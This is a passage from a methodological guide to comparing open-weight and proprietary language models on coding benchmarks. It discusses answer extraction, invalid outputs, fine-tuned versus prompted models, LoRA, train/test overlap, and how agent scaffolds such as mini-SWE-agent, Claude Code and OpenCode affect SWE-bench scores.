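### Extracting the answer

Chat models often put code in a block that begins with the name of the language. Cheng and Mastropaolo found that words such as "java" remained at the top of some extracted programs, which then would not compile. They removed the words before scoring because the errors could have reduced a model's pass@1 to zero.

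Akli and colleagues' script searched for standard code blocks first, then for model-specific markers, such as the tags Code Llama puts around Python. Adapting a script to individual models is fair if the researcher examines every model's replies with equal care, but a model added late in a project is likely to get less attention.

Researchers can avoid most extraction problems by forcing a tool call, which makes the model put its answer in named fields. But if they do this only for models whose APIs support it, the other models have more ways to fail. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a study of how models handle many items in one prompt, also treated models differently. When Qwen3.6-Plus ran out of reasoning tokens, the study forced it to give a final answer and counted that answer, but it excluded overlong replies from other models. Qwen3.6-Plus therefore had no invalid outputs,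 but the forced answers could lower its accuracy, which could not happen with the excluded replies.

### Reporting invalid outputs

An output is invalid if the script can't find an answer in it. If v is the share of valid outputs and a is the accuracy among them, then counting invalid outputs as errors gives a score of v × a, while excluding them gives a. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

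| | Model P | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 99% | 80% |
| Correct among valid outputs | 70% | 80% |
| Score if invalid outputs count as errors | 69.3% | 64% |
| Score if they are excluded | 70% | 80% |

P is the better choice for an automated system that needs a usable answer every time. W may suit a programmer who can copy the code out of an untidy reply. W's 80% could overstate its ability, though, if most of its invalid outputs were on the hardest tasks. Reporting v and a separately lets readers see whether a model failed at the format or at the task.

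Invalid outputs have several causes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) separates wrong answers from refusals, cut-off replies and errors in the testing software, and calculates how high scores would be if all non-answers counted as correct. For model W, this upper limit would be 84%. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Gemma 4 26B often left out the required answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly failed by writing too much. A higher token limit might help DeepSeek, but Gemma would need clearer format instructions or a better script.

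Format error rates can also depend on whether reasoning is switched on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Qwen3 models were prone to format errors in one of its tests with reasoning switched off. Invalid outputs may be rare when the answer is a single label. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), where models chose one of four labels, 98.5% of outputs were valid.

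Rudyk and colleagues excluded 23 of their 218 tasks for all six models because at least one attempt at each had produced no usable code. This kept the task set equal, but it also meant that models were not penalized for failing to produce usable code on those tasks. Removing the tasks barely changed GPT-4o's original scores, so they were not unusually hard for GPT-4o, though they may have been for other models.

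How valid programs fail can also be informative. In Khojah and colleagues' study, Mistral-22B scored 5.3 points below GPT-4o, mainly because more of its programs crashed, for example by importing something that did not exist. Fewer of its programs ran but gave a wrong result (16.7%, compared with 18.4% for GPT-4o).

A researcher can check an extraction script by reading a sample of replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 replies and found that its script worked on 98.7% of them. The sample needs to be large enough to check each model separately. With ten models, an overall rate of 98.7% could mean that the script works almost perfectly for nine of them and loses a tenth of the answers from the other.

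## Fine-tuned open models against prompted proprietary models

Many studies fine-tune an open-weight model on thousands of labelled examples and then compare it with a proprietary model that gets only a prompt. This comparison varies both the model and the amount of task data it receives, so if the open-weight model performs better, either could be the reason.

### Separating the model from the training data

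Separating the two takes four scores, one for each combination of model and method. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model P | 65% | 82% |
| Open-weight model W | 50% | 75% |

Each pair of cells answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| W fine-tuned, P prompted | W leads by 10 | The model and the training together |
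| Both prompted | P leads by 15 | The models without task training |
| Both fine-tuned | P leads by 7 | The models after the same training |
| W fine-tuned, W prompted | Gain of 25 | The effect of training on W |
| P fine-tuned, P prompted | Gain of 17 | The effect of training on P |

Studies with the common design report only the first row. W leads by 10 points there because it started 15 points behind and gained 25 from training. P scores higher whenever both models get the same treatment, so W's lead doesn't show that it is the better model. The 2026 study of writing test cases found a similar pattern with Mistral and the GPT-4.1 models.

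Prompted models can also differ in how much task data they use. A prompt may contain no solved examples, three random ones, or twenty that the researcher's software picked from thousands for their similarity to the test case. In the last case, the proprietary model benefits from the whole labelled collection, although its weights do not change.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W as it was and trains a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

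W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses a small rank, r. Full fine-tuning trains d × k numbers per matrix, while LoRA trains r × (d + k).

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. This saves much memory, because training software has to keep several extra values for every number it adjusts. But LoRA can make only a limited range of changes to the matrix, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same eight columns of B.

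Google Cloud lets customers tune open models such as Llama 3.1 with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, customers choose an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4 or 8, which affects how many parameters the service trains and probably corresponds to the LoRA rank. When a paper reports that both an open and a proprietary model were fine-tuned, the researchers may therefore have changed all the weights of the open model but trained only a small adapter for the proprietary one.

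### Learning a dataset's labels

Peña and Herbold used the uneven design on a large scale in SELU. They fully fine-tuned 22 open models with 60.5 million to 7 billion parameters, and prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with zero or three solved examples. The 22 tasks include deciding whether a requirement concerns security, predicting why moderators closed a question on a developer forum, and estimating the effort a job will take. The ranking covers 20 tasks because some of the models could not do the other two. Scores are macro F1 on 19 tasks and a measure of closeness to the true value on the effort task.

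| Model | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | Fine-tuned | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuned | 0.747 |
| BERT base | Fine-tuned | 0.716 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Fine-tuned | 0.714 |
| TF-IDF with XGBoost | Trained from scratch | 0.645 |
| GPT-4o | Three examples | 0.601 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three examples | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o | No examples | 0.573 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No examples | 0.572 |

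GPT-2 dates from 2019 and cannot hold a useful conversation about code, yet it scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of that lead probably comes from the labelled examples used to train it. The TF-IDF baseline, which was trained on labelled examples too, beat both proprietary models. It counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight, and trains a set of decision trees to predict labels from the counts. It starts training with no information about English or programming, so its result must come from the labelled examples.

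The open models had far more task data than GPT-4o. Peña and Herbold used 80% of each dataset for training. One task, sorting issue reports into bugs, enhancements and questions, has 803,417 reports, so the open models had about 643,000 labelled reports for it, while GPT-4o had three at most. A report such as "The app freezes when I'm offline. Could it retry instead?" could be a bug or a request for an enhancement. A model trained on these reports can learn which label maintainers usually choose in such cases, whereas a model with only a definition of each label has to guess. Some tasks have seven or eleven labels, so three examples can't show them all.

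The choice of open model mattered much less. The top 18 all scored between 0.709 and 0.755, although CodeLlama has about 60 times as many weights as BERT base.

SELU is good evidence that fine-tuning works well when a team has plenty of labels. It doesn't show that GPT-2 understands bug reports better than GPT-4o, and it provides little evidence about newer proprietary models. A newer model might do much better on tasks where the label follows from the definition, such as deciding whether a requirement concerns security. It would have less of an advantage in predicting moderators' habits, which it could learn only from examples.

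The researchers also put unequal effort into tuning. They tried a range of settings for the TF-IDF baseline but trained each language model once with common settings, lowering the learning rate only for two model families that were otherwise unstable. BERT large scored 0.626, well below the smaller BERT base, and RoBERTa large scored 0.574 against 0.711 for its smaller version. Peña and Herbold suspect that these large models needed more careful settings. They used one plain prompt template for the proprietary models, so better prompts might have raised those scores too.

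The open and proprietary models also gave their answers in different forms. For classification, Peña and Herbold gave each open model a new output layer with one output per label, so it could not produce an invalid label. GPT-4o and Claude had to write their labels as text, and a badly formatted answer counted as wrong. The researchers also prompted some of the open models, which would have allowed a comparison with both kinds of model prompted, but these produced so many invalid outputs that the paper omits the results.

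### Putting labelled examples in the prompt

The December 2025 study *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* fills three of the four cells and tests several kinds of prompt. The models had to identify which of four types of flaw, such as buffer overflows and null pointer errors, each function contained. The researchers used only vulnerable functions and said so in the prompt. The scores therefore measure how well a model identifies the type of flaw, which is easier than deciding whether there is one.

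The researchers found similar examples by turning each labelled function into a list of numbers and searching for the lists closest to the test function's. "Exact match" in this table is the share of functions for which a model named all the right flaws and no others.

| Model | Labelled examples | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | None | 36.35% | 17.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 10 random ones in the prompt | 65.69% | 38.9% |
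| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 10 similar ones in the prompt | 71.43% | 48.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 20 similar ones in the prompt | 74.05% | 52.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | Fine-tuned on 2,000 | 59.31% | 33.1% |
| DistilBERT | Fine-tuned | 83.33% | 69.3% |
| DistilGPT2 | Fine-tuned | 89.53% | 80.7% |
| CodeBERT | Fine-tuned | 91.22% | 84.8% |

CodeBERT led Gemini by 55 points when Gemini's prompt had no examples, and by 17 when it had 20 similar examples. Most of the improvement came from having any examples at all, although the study emphasizes choosing similar ones. Ten random examples raised F1 by 29 points, and choosing similar ones instead added about six more. Even random examples show how often each flaw occurs in the dataset and which flaws tend to appear together.

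DistilGPT2 came within two points of CodeBERT, although it was pretrained on ordinary text and CodeBERT's pretraining included code. As in SELU, the labels seem to have mattered more than the pretraining. Either model might not find the same flaws in code from other sources.

The study has no score for a prompted open model. CodeBERT and DistilBERT don't generate text, so a researcher can't prompt them for an answer in the usual way. Getting that score would require an open-weight chat model that can do the task both before and after fine-tuning.

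### Fine-tuning a proprietary model

CodeBERT scored 55 points higher than Gemini prompted without examples. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's score by 23 points, which left it 32 points behind CodeBERT. That remaining gap is not a reliable comparison of the models themselves, because Google's service controlled how Gemini was trained. The researchers used the service's default settings and limited the training set to 2,000 randomly chosen functions to comply with its guidelines. The paper does not make clear whether CodeBERT was trained on the same 2,000 functions or on more.

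*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gives an independent reason to doubt Google's fine-tuning service. It fine-tuned OpenAI and Google models on small sets of new facts, then asked them the training questions again. GPT-4o mini answered between 96% and 100% correctly. Gemini-1.5-Flash answered no more than 6% correctly on recent news, fictional people and renamed code functions, even after as many as 30 passes through some of the data, and 26% on medical guidelines. Learning facts is different from learning to classify, and Gemini clearly learned something from the vulnerability data. Still, since it could barely repeat its training answers in these tests, its fine-tuning was not equivalent to CodeBERT's in any useful sense.

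Wu and colleagues also note that these services gave researchers little control over fine-tuning. OpenAI let users set the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, and Google also let them set the adapter size. A researcher with downloaded weights can change the training method and inspect intermediate versions of the model.

For current proprietary models, access to fine-tuning is often a bigger obstacle than control over it. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and all their fine-tuned versions. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a study that fine-tuned GPT-4.1, including the people who ran it. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, among the models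 customers can fine-tune.

Google still offers fine-tuning for fairly recent models, and its *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* takes users through the process with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For models that reason before answering, Google Cloud suggests turning reasoning off, or to its lowest level, after fine-tuning, because the training data contains only final answers. If the resulting model is compared with an ordinary Gemini that reasons, the two again differ in both fine-tuning and reasoning. Running the ordinary model at the same reasoning setting would separate the two effects.

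Google can customize its own models much more extensively than its customers can. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained on roughly a trillion tokens of data that included Google's internal code, reviews, bug fixes and documentation. In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 of its developers to this version or the ordinary one and analysed seven working days of use. Developers with the customized model needed 23% fewer exchanges to get what they wanted, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 17% higher.

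Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Pro for nearly all their work, so the test isolates the effect of extra training far better than the studies that compare different models. However, it may overstate that effect for a company starting from scratch. Some developers in the group with ordinary Gemini looked for ways to "restore" their access to the customized model, which suggests that they were used to it and had adapted their prompts. The gains on fixed tests were also smaller, at 5% on both Google's internal programming tasks and SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up subset of 500 issues. These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the underlying scores.

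Extra training can also damage skills that a test of the target task doesn't cover. When Kini and colleagues continued training Gemini from the end of its general training, its performance on other coding tests collapsed. They then started from an earlier point and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data.

| Version | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
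| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Extra training from the end point | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| Extra training from an earlier point | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

Companies that publish weights usually release only the finished model, so outsiders often can't fully reproduce this solution. The loss hardly matters if a team only needs a model to label bug reports. For a general coding assistant, the comparison should include tasks outside the training data.

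The paper rejects LoRA as lacking the capacity for so much data, but reports no test of this. It also has no results for open-weight models, because they didn't fit Google's training systems or its rules on internal code. A company with similar data therefore can't use the paper to decide whether to train an open-weight model or prompt Gemini.

### Training on another model's transcripts

For agents, the training data often comes from a stronger model. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia had the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt programming issues in OpenHands, a scaffold, and recorded its actions. They then trained smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models to produce the same actions, in two stages. The first stage used 300,000 transcripts in which the larger model could read and edit files but not run the project's code. The second used 13,000 in which it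 could also run code and tests.

SWE-HERO-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model, resolved 62.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.6% for the larger model it learned from. Without the first training stage, it resolved 55.7%. The gap between the two models was wider on a set of issues in several programming languages, where SWE-HERO-32B resolved 44.1% and the larger model resolved 54.7%. The transcripts it learned from were all in Python, so some of its skill may be specific to that language.

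SWE-HERO-32B's score is almost identical to the 62.3% that Brand and Denain cited for Claude 3.7 in mid-2025, but comparing the two would again set a fine-tuned open model against a prompted proprietary one. SWE-HERO-32B was fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of transcripts of the same kind of task, all from the scaffold the researchers then used to test it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much similar training Claude had. "Prompted" describes only what the researcher did, and the vendor may have already trained the model heavily on fixing issues.

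The 62.2% score reflects the larger model's work as well as the smaller model's ability, so a fair account of the cost would include producing the transcripts. The score is still just as useful to a team choosing an agent to run on its own machines.

### Overlap between training and test data

A fine-tuned model can gain an unfair advantage if its training examples are too similar to the test questions. This differs from contamination during the model's original training because the researcher controls the fine-tuning data and can check it.

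Peña and Herbold split their datasets at random, so a report in the test set may come from the same project and week as one in the training set. The fine-tuned model can therefore learn a project's vocabulary and labelling habits, which a model prompted without examples cannot do. Splitting by date or project reduces this advantage.

| Split | Training data | Team it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Reports from the same projects and period as the test | One that has labelled part of an archive and wants the rest labelled |
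| By date | Only older reports, usually from the same projects | One that will label new reports in its existing projects |
| By project | Reports from other projects | One that will use the model on a project with no labels |

The same prompted model should score about equally well under all three splits, provided the test sets are similarly difficult. Comparing the fine-tuned model's lead under two splits can therefore show how much of it comes from familiarity. If the model leads by 15 points under a random split and by 5 under a project split, about 10 points of the lead come from training on other reports from the same projects.

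*Lingma SWE-GPT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an older study of agents, shows how to separate training and test data by project. The researchers collected about 90,000 code changes from 4,000 repositories and removed every repository that also appeared in SWE-bench. Their 72-billion-parameter open model resolved 30.2% of the issues in SWE-benchVerified, close to GPT-4o's 31.8%, and it can't have done so by learning about the test projects from this training data.

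Ludwig and colleagues guarded against a different kind of leak, since a project's version history can contain the fix for the issue an agent is working on. They deleted all later changes before recording the transcripts, so the larger model could not look up the fix and the smaller one could not learn to do so. They don't say in the main text whether they also excluded the benchmark's projects from the training tasks.

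Duplicates can inflate a fine-tuned model's score even when the split between training and test data looks sensible, because programmers copy functions between projects. Suppose a fifth of the test functions have a near-copy in the training set. A fine-tuned model gets 98% of those right and 70% of the others, for a total of 75.6%. A prompted model gets 72% of both groups right. The fine-tuned model leads by 3.6 points overall but trails by 2 points on the functions that have no near-copy in its training set.

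One check that takes little compute is to copy the labels of the most similar training example instead of using a language model. In the vulnerability study, this gave an exact match for 41.8% of functions, compared with 33.1% for the fine-tuned Gemini. Near-copies of training functions in the test set could explain this result, but so could a few very common combinations of flaws, and the paper does not describe how the researchers split the data. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by measuring how often the most common combination occurs and by separately scoring the test functions that have a close match in the training set.

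### When the uneven comparison is useful

The best defence of the uneven design is that it compares two options a team could actually choose. A company with 5,000 labelled reports can train an open-weight model on its own machines. It can also prompt GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but may have no way to fine-tune either. In that case, a score for a fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra would interest researchers but would not help the company.

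This defence works only if the study tests each option fairly. After collecting 5,000 labelled examples, the company would have no good reason to leave them all out of the prompt. The study should therefore retrieve similar examples from the same set for the proprietary model's prompt, as the vulnerability study did. SELU used only three examples, so by that standard it underestimates how well prompting can work.

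The labels also cost money, so it helps to measure how the open-weight model improves with more training data. For one 14-billion-parameter model, Ludwig and colleagues increased the number of code changes used to produce the first-stage transcripts from 4,000 to 150,000. The model's resolve rate rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, with the fastest gains before 32,000. On a graph of resolve rate against training examples, a horizontal line for the prompted proprietary model shows how many examples the open-weight model needs to match it.

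If a researcher can run only one more test, the best choice is usually to prompt the open-weight model before fine-tuning it. This requires no further training or vendor cooperation, and it shows how much of the final difference comes from fine-tuning and how much existed beforehand.

The conclusion's wording should match the cells the researcher filled. These examples use the invented scores for P and W from the start of the section and assume 5,000 labelled reports.

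| Cells filled | Conclusion they support |
|---|---|
| W fine-tuned, P prompted | "Fine-tuning W on 5,000 reports gave better labels than prompting P." |
| The same, plus W prompted | "W trailed P by 15 points when both were prompted, and gained 25 from fine-tuning." |
| All four | "P led W by 7 points after both were fine-tuned on the same 5,000 reports." |

None of these findings shows that open models are better at classifying issue reports. Peña and Herbold advise teams to avoid proprietary models for tasks like SELU's unless the performance difference does not matter or they cannot do the extra work of fine-tuning. Their results support that advice for a team that has similar amounts of labelled data and is choosing between a fine-tuned open model and GPT-4o with a basic prompt. A team considering a newer model, or a prompt with well-chosen examples, would need to run the comparison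 again.

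## The agent program around the model

Nvidia's researchers tested SWE-HERO-32B in OpenHands, the scaffold that produced its training transcripts. It might have scored lower in a scaffold with different tools. Every comparison on repository tasks has this problem to some degree, because a scaffold can suit one model better than another even when both get the same prompt, tools and limits.

### One task from prompt to patch

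*SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.5-Plus worked on cloud-init, a Python project that sets up cloud servers. The scaffold was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The researchers had emptied 22 functions that handle host names and address lookup, and the model had to restore them from a written description. A scaffold handles an ordinary bug report in much the same way.

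1. The scaffold sent the model the description and the tools it could use.
2. The model asked to search the project and read several files. The scaffold carried out each request and returned the output in the next turn.
3. The model wrote the missing functions and ran a few tests on them, which passed.
4. It then ran a broader set of tests, which reported 14 failures and 12 errors. The model traced them to another emptied function, `uniq_list`, in a different file.
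5. It restored that function and ran the tests again. This time they passed.
6. A separate program applied the finished patch to a clean copy of the project and ran two hidden test files. All seven checks passed, so the task counted as resolved.

The run took 47 tool calls. If a limit had ended it after step 3, the patch would have lacked `uniq_list` and could have failed.

A scaffold adds at least five settings to a comparison:

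| Setting | What it determines | How it can favour one model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Whether the model edits files with shell commands or special editing tools | The model may have trained with similar tools |
| Turn limit | How many times the model can act | A model that takes many small steps runs out first |
| Time limit | How long the run can last | A model on a slow host gets fewer turns |
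| History handling | Whether the scaffold resends the whole conversation or shortens it | A model with a small context window loses more |
| Retries | Whether a failed request or crashed run gets another chance | Retries help a model whose host is unreliable |

How the scaffold handles history has a large effect on cost. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the scaffold resends the full history every turn, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total input tokens, from about 2.6 million for 50 turns to about 10 million for 100.

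Researchers cannot always set the same limits on every scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, capped two scaffolds at 40 turns but not a third, OpenCode, because their testing software could not pass it a turn limit. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs reached 40 turns or more.

### A shared scaffold or each model's own product

Researchers can run every model in the same simple scaffold, or run each in the product its maker built for it. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard uses a shared scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. It gives every model the same configuration and a single tool, the bash command line. The maintainers fix general faults in the setup but do not tune it to raise scores. The testing company Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent for its *SWE-bench Verified*, so that the result depends on the model rather than on specialized tools.

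Open-weight models have done well under these conditions. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the top ten models on the Bash Only board, four of which are open-weight. One of these, MiniMax M2.5, resolved 75.8% of the 500 issues, five issues fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.8%. By September, Vals AI reported 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

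Both boards run mini-SWE-agent on the same issues, but they use different settings, so their scores are not interchangeable. The Bash Only board sets the temperature to 0 for models that accept it, while Vals AI keeps each provider's defaults and raises the token limit to the maximum. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 tied at 72.8% on the Bash Only board, but GPT-5.2 led by 75.8% to 71.4% on Vals AI's. Chance could explain much of the difference between the two boards' results.

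The main argument for a shared scaffold is that it removes one difference between the models being compared. A shared scaffold is also easier for others to rerun than a commercial product that changes every few weeks. Epoch AI adds that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. The argument for testing models in commercial products is that people use those products. A company that would run GPT in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, learns little from GPT's score in a scaffold it won't use.

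A shared scaffold may also favour models trained with similar tools. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested models on 731 tasks harder than SWE-bench's. It used Terminus-2, another scaffold with only a command line, and also ran the GPT models in Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Maker's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
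| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, while Anthropic reported 53.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the shared scaffold but trailed it by 4.3 on the makers' own figures. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, CAIS's result was within 0.2 points of Anthropic's. The small GPT models scored 12 to 15 points lower when run in Terminus-2 instead of Codex. They probably depend more on Codex's tools, since all three models could use the same command line.

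*AgencyBench* (2026) offers another example of a model doing much better with its maker's tools. It scored models on ten long computer tasks, both in its own scaffold and in agent kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *AgencyBench*'s scaffold, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 57.4 to 50.8. With each model in its own maker's kit, Claude led by 71.3 to 58.7. Ten tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely, but Claude's gain of 20.5 points is large enough to take seriously.

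Models do not always score higher in their vendors' own products. Vals AI found that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% of issues in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But both models did much less work in the products. Claude Opus 4.8 took just over two minutes per task in Claude Code, compared with more than nine in mini-SWE-agent, and cost about a third as much. The products may have used less reasoning by default, so the lower scores don't show that their tools are worse.

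An open-weight model may have no product of its own, so a comparison that uses products has to run it in some other agent program. The main results in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) come from Claude models mostly in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent. This is a reasonable way to compare complete systems, and Dan and colleagues label them as such. But when the open-weight Kimi K3 scores 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9% in Codex, the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

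### How much the scaffold changes a score

On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the score of GPT-5, a proprietary model, by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI. These are the largest differences for only one model of each kind, so they do not show that open-weight models are generally more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

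Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its own scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, according to the changelog in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It then re-ran key models, and their scores improved significantly. Because these changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone. A proprietary model's score from after the upgrade is also not comparable with an open-weight model's score from before it.

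The current scaffold lets a model take one action at a time and shows it how many tokens it has left after each turn. A model can use 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens of cached input. If it exceeds either limit, the scaffold submits whatever the model has done so far. Besides a command line, the model gets an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patching tool. Epoch AI chose these because other developers often adopt them, but GPT and Claude models are likely to be most familiar with them. The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI added support for Claude Code and Codex as alternatives.

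Other studies found that the scaffold made little difference to most models. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in the mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi scaffolds on 642 repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Those two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for variation. Scores for Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5 points, from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

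The scaffold affected Kimi K3's token use more than GLM-5.3's. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold. A scaffold that reduces token use with one model may therefore not do so with another.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* also found larger differences between models than between scaffolds. On its tasks, which involve speeding up software, GLM led DeepSeek by 12.7 points on average, while the largest average difference between scaffolds was 3.3 points and could be due to chance. Still, GLM and DeepSeek did best in OpenHands, and Qwen did best in Claude Code.

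Vats and Golev tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens per solved task varied about 40-fold. The 40-fold figure is doubtful because Qwen's total in Goose, the scaffold that used the fewest tokens, is only about 750 tokens per turn. That seems too few for a scaffold that starts by sending the model a list of the project's files. Goose may not count repeated input the way the other scaffolds do, and Vats and Golev list differences in token counting as a possible cause.

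The scaffold can matter much more on other tasks. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the constraints they are given. GPT-5.4 Mini's main score was 58.5% in OpenCode but 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. Switching between these two widely used scaffolds changed the gap between the models by 38 points. The comparison covers whole scaffolds, including their prompts and tools, so it does not show which part caused the change.

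Better models may be less sensitive to the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. The lowest score in that range came from the older Opus 4, so part of the range reflects a difference between the two models.

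### Does the gap depend on the scaffold?

SWE-Nexus, published in October 2026, provides the best evidence on this question because it ran both kinds of model in the same three scaffolds. Its 600 tasks come from 105 projects and are split equally among six programming languages. To create a task, an automated system ran a project's tests, recorded which functions they used, and emptied those functions. It kept the task only if the tests passed on the original code and at least one failed on the emptied version. Most tasks combine several test files. The median task has 35 emptied functions, and restoring the original code changes 433 lines.

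Yu and colleagues tested 12 models in Claude Code, Cline and OpenCode. Each run could take up to 200 turns and 6,600 seconds, with up to 32,000 output tokens per request. If time ran out, the researchers graded the patch as it stood. The table gives the share of tasks that each model fully solved in one attempt.

| Model | Kind, as listed | Claude Code | Cline | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 37.8% | 26.5% | 29.7% |
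| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 33.7% | 31.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Proprietary | 29.0% | 27.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 26.8% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 19.3% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Proprietary | 12.8% | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 34.2% | 30.3% | 26.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 23.7% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open-weight | 21.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
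| GLM-5 | Open-weight | 16.8% | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Open-weight | 15.2% | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 10.7% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

The average gap between proprietary and open-weight models hardly depends on the scaffold. Proprietary models led by about six points in Claude Code and Cline, and by just under five in OpenCode. With one attempt per task, chance could easily produce a difference of that size between scaffolds.

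The gap depends more on how the models are classified. Yu and colleagues list Qwen3.5-Plus as proprietary, but they cite the model card of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is open-weight. Counting it as open-weight widens the gap to about ten points in Claude Code and Cline, and seven in OpenCode.

Comparisons between individual models are much less stable. Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 3.6 points in Claude Code and 3.2 in OpenCode, but trailed it by 3.8 in Cline. Claude gained the most from Claude Code, its maker's own product, but GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also did best there, so it seems to be a good scaffold for several models.

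The ranking also depends on how success is measured. Yu and colleagues also gave partial credit, weighted by how much of the missing code each passing test covered. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 led on this measure with 59.7%, compared with 51.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus completed more whole tasks. The average gap between proprietary and open-weight models was 7 to 8 points in all three scaffolds.

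Yu and colleagues do not list reasoning effort or temperature among the settings common to all runs, so differences in these could account for part of the gap. Many of the combined tasks also share test files, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 600 separate tasks would.

### Do weak scaffolds hold back open-weight models more?

Epoch AI argues that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Open-weight models have often been weaker than the best proprietary ones, so a poor scaffold might make the gap look larger than it is.

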